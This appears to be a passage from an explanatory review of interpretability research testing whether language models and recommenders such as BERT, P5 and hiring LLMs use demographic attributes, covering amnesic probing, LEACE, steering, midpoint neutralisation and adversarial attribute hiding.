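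The probe detected the start and end of phrases well, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is too few to establish much about the general relationship.

The result for phrases applies only to BERT's last step. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

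#### Damage from the removal itself

Ravichander and colleagues point out that a model that performs equally well without a property did not need it, but a fall in performance is harder to interpret because the model may have lost something else. To erase grammatical role, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, and removing that many random directions harmed performance almost as much.

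In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these tests. In two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. They then tried two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE is proven to prevent any linear probe from recovering the property.

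With these methods, removing grammatical role reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to between 79% and 87%, compared with 8.7% in the original results. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than half a percentage point. BERT appears to use grammatical role, but far less than it appeared to in the original results.

For gender in P5, mean projection would remove one direction, the difference between the average vectors for women and men. It might miss information that a seven-layer classifier can find. In the earlier example, where women's two numbers have the same sign and men's have opposite signs, both groups average (0, 0), so there is no difference to remove.

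The direction might encode a taste for musicals as well as gender. Elazar and colleagues check for this problem by giving the model the true value of the removed property, retraining its last step and seeing whether performance recovers. If giving P5 each user's recorded gender this way restored the quality of its recommendations, gender would be enough to make up for what it had lost. Otherwise, the removal had probably taken out more than gender.

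### Steering the model towards a group

Steering adds information to the vectors instead of removing it. The weights of a linear probe for "female" point in the direction that the probe associates with women, so a researcher can add them to a vector *x*:

x′ = x + N v

Here *v* is the probe's weight vector and *N* sets the strength. Chen and colleagues did this in ten layers of LLaMa2Chat-13B, with *N* = 8, for every token of the answer.

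The test used 30 questions for each attribute, such as "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" The chatbot answered each question twice, once steered towards each of two contrasting groups, and GPT-4 had to match each answer to its group. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

| Attribute | Success with control probes | Success with reading probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 0.90 |
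| Gender | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Education | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Chen and colleagues trained the reading probes, described earlier, on vectors from the end of an added sentence about the attribute, and the control probes on vectors from the end of the user's own last message. For gender, the difference in success is only four questions out of 30. But across all four attributes, the control probes succeeded on about 117 of 120 questions and the reading probes on 105, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

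The reading probes detected every attribute slightly more accurately than the control probes but were worse for steering. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the control probes were trained on vectors the chatbot computes when it is about to answer many kinds of request, while the reading probes were trained only on vectors it computes when it is about to name an attribute.

Suppose, for example, that two numbers in a vector both tend to be higher for women, but only the first affects the answer. If the second is less noisy, a good reading probe gives it more weight, say 3 to 1. Moving the vector 8 units along the probe's direction then raises the first number by only 2.5. A probe with the weights reversed would detect gender less accurately, but moving the vector the same distance along its direction would raise the first number by 7.6.

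#### Natural use or an artificial push

Steering can change an answer in ways a user would not expect. When Chen and colleagues asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

This shows that the added vector can affect the answer, but not that the chatbot normally infers a user's status and answers accordingly. Adding the vector may work much like adding "I have a low income" to the prompt. A model could respond to that statement without inferring income from ordinary conversation.

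A strong push can also produce vectors unlike any that occur in normal use. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, answers mentioned the chosen group more often as the push got stronger, until they consisted only of the group's name.

The same researchers found that steering added assumptions better than it removed them. When users had stated their group but then talked about things associated with another, steering towards the stated group made it the most likely continuation in more than 77% of conversations. When users had not stated a group, the researchers steered towards "no information" to cancel the stereotype, but the models' answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

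### Setting the attribute to a neutral value

A better test of natural use is to take a difference that already exists in a model's decisions and check whether neutralising the attribute removes that difference. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using language models that decided which job applicants to interview.

Applicants' names were the main signal of race and gender, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple tests. When the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

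Karvonen and Marks then took the difference between the average vectors for two groups, using a separate set of synthetic examples. They rescaled it to get a direction *u* of length 1, and moved every vector to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If women average 6 along this direction and men average 2, then *b* is 4 and every applicant ends up at 4. Steering would instead add the same amount to each applicant's starting value.

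In the edited open models, the gaps fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. The edit had only small side effects. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma 3.

This is fairly strong evidence that the models were using race and gender. The method also worked on CVs that had no names but mentioned an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. Colleges differ in prestige as well as racial makeup, but the direction for race came from examples unrelated to these CVs.

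#### Recognising a group and stereotyping it

A model may recognise an attribute through one set of internal features and act on it through another. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested this by asking Gemma 2 9B to assign a gender or race to names and to professions. The names had recorded answers, whereas assigning a gender to "engineer" requires a stereotype. They measured bias as how far the model's answers for professions were from an even split.

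They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, and switched off the 100 features in each layer that most influenced the answers about names. For gender, this reduced bias about professions by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. For race, bias fell by 34.2% and accuracy on names fell by 2.1%.

So recognition and stereotyping are at least partly separate, though most of the bias remained. The results depended heavily on the choice of features. One alternative increased racial bias by more than 95%, and another reduced accuracy on names by 14.5% with little effect on bias. Removing the features that best identify gender may therefore leave intact the ones that affect decisions.

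### Training P5 to hide an attribute

Hua and colleagues used a different approach, which they call counterfactually fair prompts. They place one trained prompt before the encoder's input to hide an attribute and another before the decoder's input to keep the recommendations accurate. P5's own parameters stay frozen. Training minimises

L = Σ over users (L_rec − λ × L_dis)

L_rec is the loss for recommending the correct item. L_dis is the loss of a classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the average of the user's token vectors. Subtracting L_dis trains the prompts to make the classifier fail, and λ sets the weight of this term.

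Suppose L_rec is 2.00 and the classifier gives a user's correct gender a probability of 0.8, so L_dis is 0.22. With λ at 1, the total is 1.78. If a change to the prompts lowers that probability to 0.5, L_dis rises to 0.69 and the total falls to 1.31. With λ at 10, the same change would lower the total even if it raised L_rec by 4, so a high λ can seriously harm the recommendations.

The prompts could also succeed by making men's vectors look like women's and women's look like men's. A new classifier could easily recover gender from those vectors by swapping its answers. Hua and colleagues therefore alternate between training the prompts and retraining the classifier on the altered vectors.

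The table gives the results on MovieLens with viewing histories in the input. "Top-1 hits" is the percentage of cases in which the model ranked the correct film first.

| Attribute hidden | Top-1 hits, T5-based model | AUC before and after | Top-1 hits, OpenLlama-3B | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.34 | | 33.70 | |
| Gender | 26.82 | 74.71 → 54.19 | 31.72 | 73.39 → 54.38 |
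| Age | 31.23 | 67.40 → 52.91 | 32.69 | 59.59 → 52.25 |
| Occupation | 31.66 | 56.50 → 50.00 | 33.70 | 50.43 → 50.43 |

The T5-based model appeared to rely on gender but not on age or occupation. If each of the 6,040 users was tested once, the difference between two hit rates has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The 3.5-point fall for gender is much larger than that, but the gains for age and occupation could be due to chance.

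#### Extra training in recommendation

Hua and colleagues train the prompts to recommend as well as to hide attributes. The loss includes L_rec, and after every 20 batches they add 10 or 20 training steps on L_rec alone. The change in hits therefore combines the drop from hiding an attribute with any gain from this extra training. If the extra training raised hits by 2 points, hiding age lowered them by about 1.1 points and hiding gender by about 5.5.

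P5's vectors revealed little about occupation, so there was little to hide. The gain of 1.3 points after P5 was trained to hide it may therefore come mostly from the extra training, and gives a rough estimate of that training's benefit. But on Insurance, top-1 hits fell from 84.56% to 82.62% after P5 was trained to hide occupation, to 82.08% for age and to 80.63% for marital status, so extra training does not reliably help.

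The experiments lack a control prompt trained only to recommend, with λ at 0. Hua and colleagues tested values as low as 0.1 and found that higher values hid attributes better but made recommendations worse. For the main experiments, they chose λ from 1, 5, 10 and 100. If gender needed a higher value than age, that alone could explain part of the difference in how much recommendations worsened.

A second control would hide something as easy to detect as gender but unrelated to it, such as whether most of a user's films belong to a randomly chosen half of the catalogue. If that also caused a 3.5-point fall, the original fall would reflect the damage from hiding any pattern in viewing histories.

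The classifier also uses only the vectors for the user's tokens, but P5's decoder uses the vectors for every token, including the film tokens. An AUC near 50% therefore doesn't show that the decoder has lost access to gender. To test more directly whether P5 uses gender, a researcher could apply the midpoint method of Karvonen and Marks to all of the encoder's vectors and count how many users get different recommendations. Counting hits alone isn't enough to detect these changes, because a model can recommend different films without becoming less accurate.

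### Information that survives removal

Hua and colleagues also trained the hiding prompts against a soft prompt instead of a classifier. They report the results for marital status on Insurance and describe those for the other attributes as similar. After this training, a soft prompt recovered almost nothing, with an AUC close to 50%, but a classifier still recovered some of the attribute. The classifier recovered less when the hiding prompt was longer.

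The failure of one recovery method therefore does not prove that the information is gone. A soft prompt relies on the decoder to produce an answer, so the hiding prompts may have blocked only that route while the user's vectors still encode the attribute. Nor does the failure of written prompts on P5 prove that the information is absent there. If one classifier fails, a different one might still succeed.

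Feng and colleagues provide a clearer test with conventional recommenders. They compared training against an opposing classifier with their own method, which moves the vectors for men and women towards one shared distribution. They then trained a new attacker on the altered user vectors. These are the results for gender on MovieLens, in percent:

| Recommender | Measure | No defence | Opposing classifier | Shared distribution |
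|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep matrix factorisation | Attacker's balanced accuracy | 74.9 | 61.1 | 50.0 |
| | Top-10 hits | 10.4 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | Attacker's balanced accuracy | 74.9 | 51.8 | 50.0 |
| | Top-10 hits | 10.6 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| LightGCN | Attacker's balanced accuracy | 70.2 | 59.8 | 50.0 |
| | Top-10 hits | 10.0 | 8.3 | 8.5 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of men identified correctly and the share of women identified correctly. Training against a classifier left a good deal of information about gender in two of the three recommenders. For one of those two, on a music dataset, it raised the attacker's accuracy from 71.6% to 98.2%. Training may have separated men's and women's vectors in a new way that the opposing classifier had not yet learned to detect.

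The shared distribution worked better, but on the music data an attacker could still identify gender from LightGCN with 64.4% accuracy. On MovieLens, completely removing gender information reduced hits in all three recommenders, which suggests that they relied on something related to gender. That could again be a taste that men and women share to different degrees.

### Differences in the advice people receive

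Researchers can also test whether a model uses an attribute by looking only at its outputs. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that significant gaps between demographic groups averaged only about $360 on salary questions. They also asked 50 yes-or-no questions each about benefits, medical care, law and politics, where the largest significant gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50.

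They also compared pairs of users to separate the effect of a person's group from that of the conversation's topic. These are the average differences in the salary that Gemma 3 12B recommended to two users:

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Talking about a different topic added about $180 to the difference, while belonging to a different group added $14 at most. The same pattern held for topic across all three models and all five subjects. Topics were the strongest predictors in a regression that explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice on a second dataset. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, and those about budgets or job hunting led to lower ones.

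Topics can still create differences between groups without the model inferring anyone's age or gender. Younger users talked more about job hunting, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. But when the researchers added topic to their regressions, the influence of demographic attributes fell by only about 14%. Topic, at least in the broad categories they used, accounts for part of an already small effect.

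These results do not conflict with those for job applicants. Names on a CV are a clear signal of gender and race, but a single conversation often contains little evidence of either, and models were poor at identifying users' groups from the same conversations. A model may use an attribute when it has enough evidence to infer it. Telling the models to ignore user characteristics reduced the differences only for political questions, which is consistent with topic, rather than inferred identity, causing most of the differences.

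A researcher could run the same comparison on P5 by pairing users with similar viewing histories instead of similar topics, then checking whether recommendations differ more between a man and a woman than between two women or two men. If they don't, gender has little effect on P5's recommendations beyond what the histories already imply. If they do, the researcher could set gender to its midpoint in the vectors and see whether the extra difference disappears.
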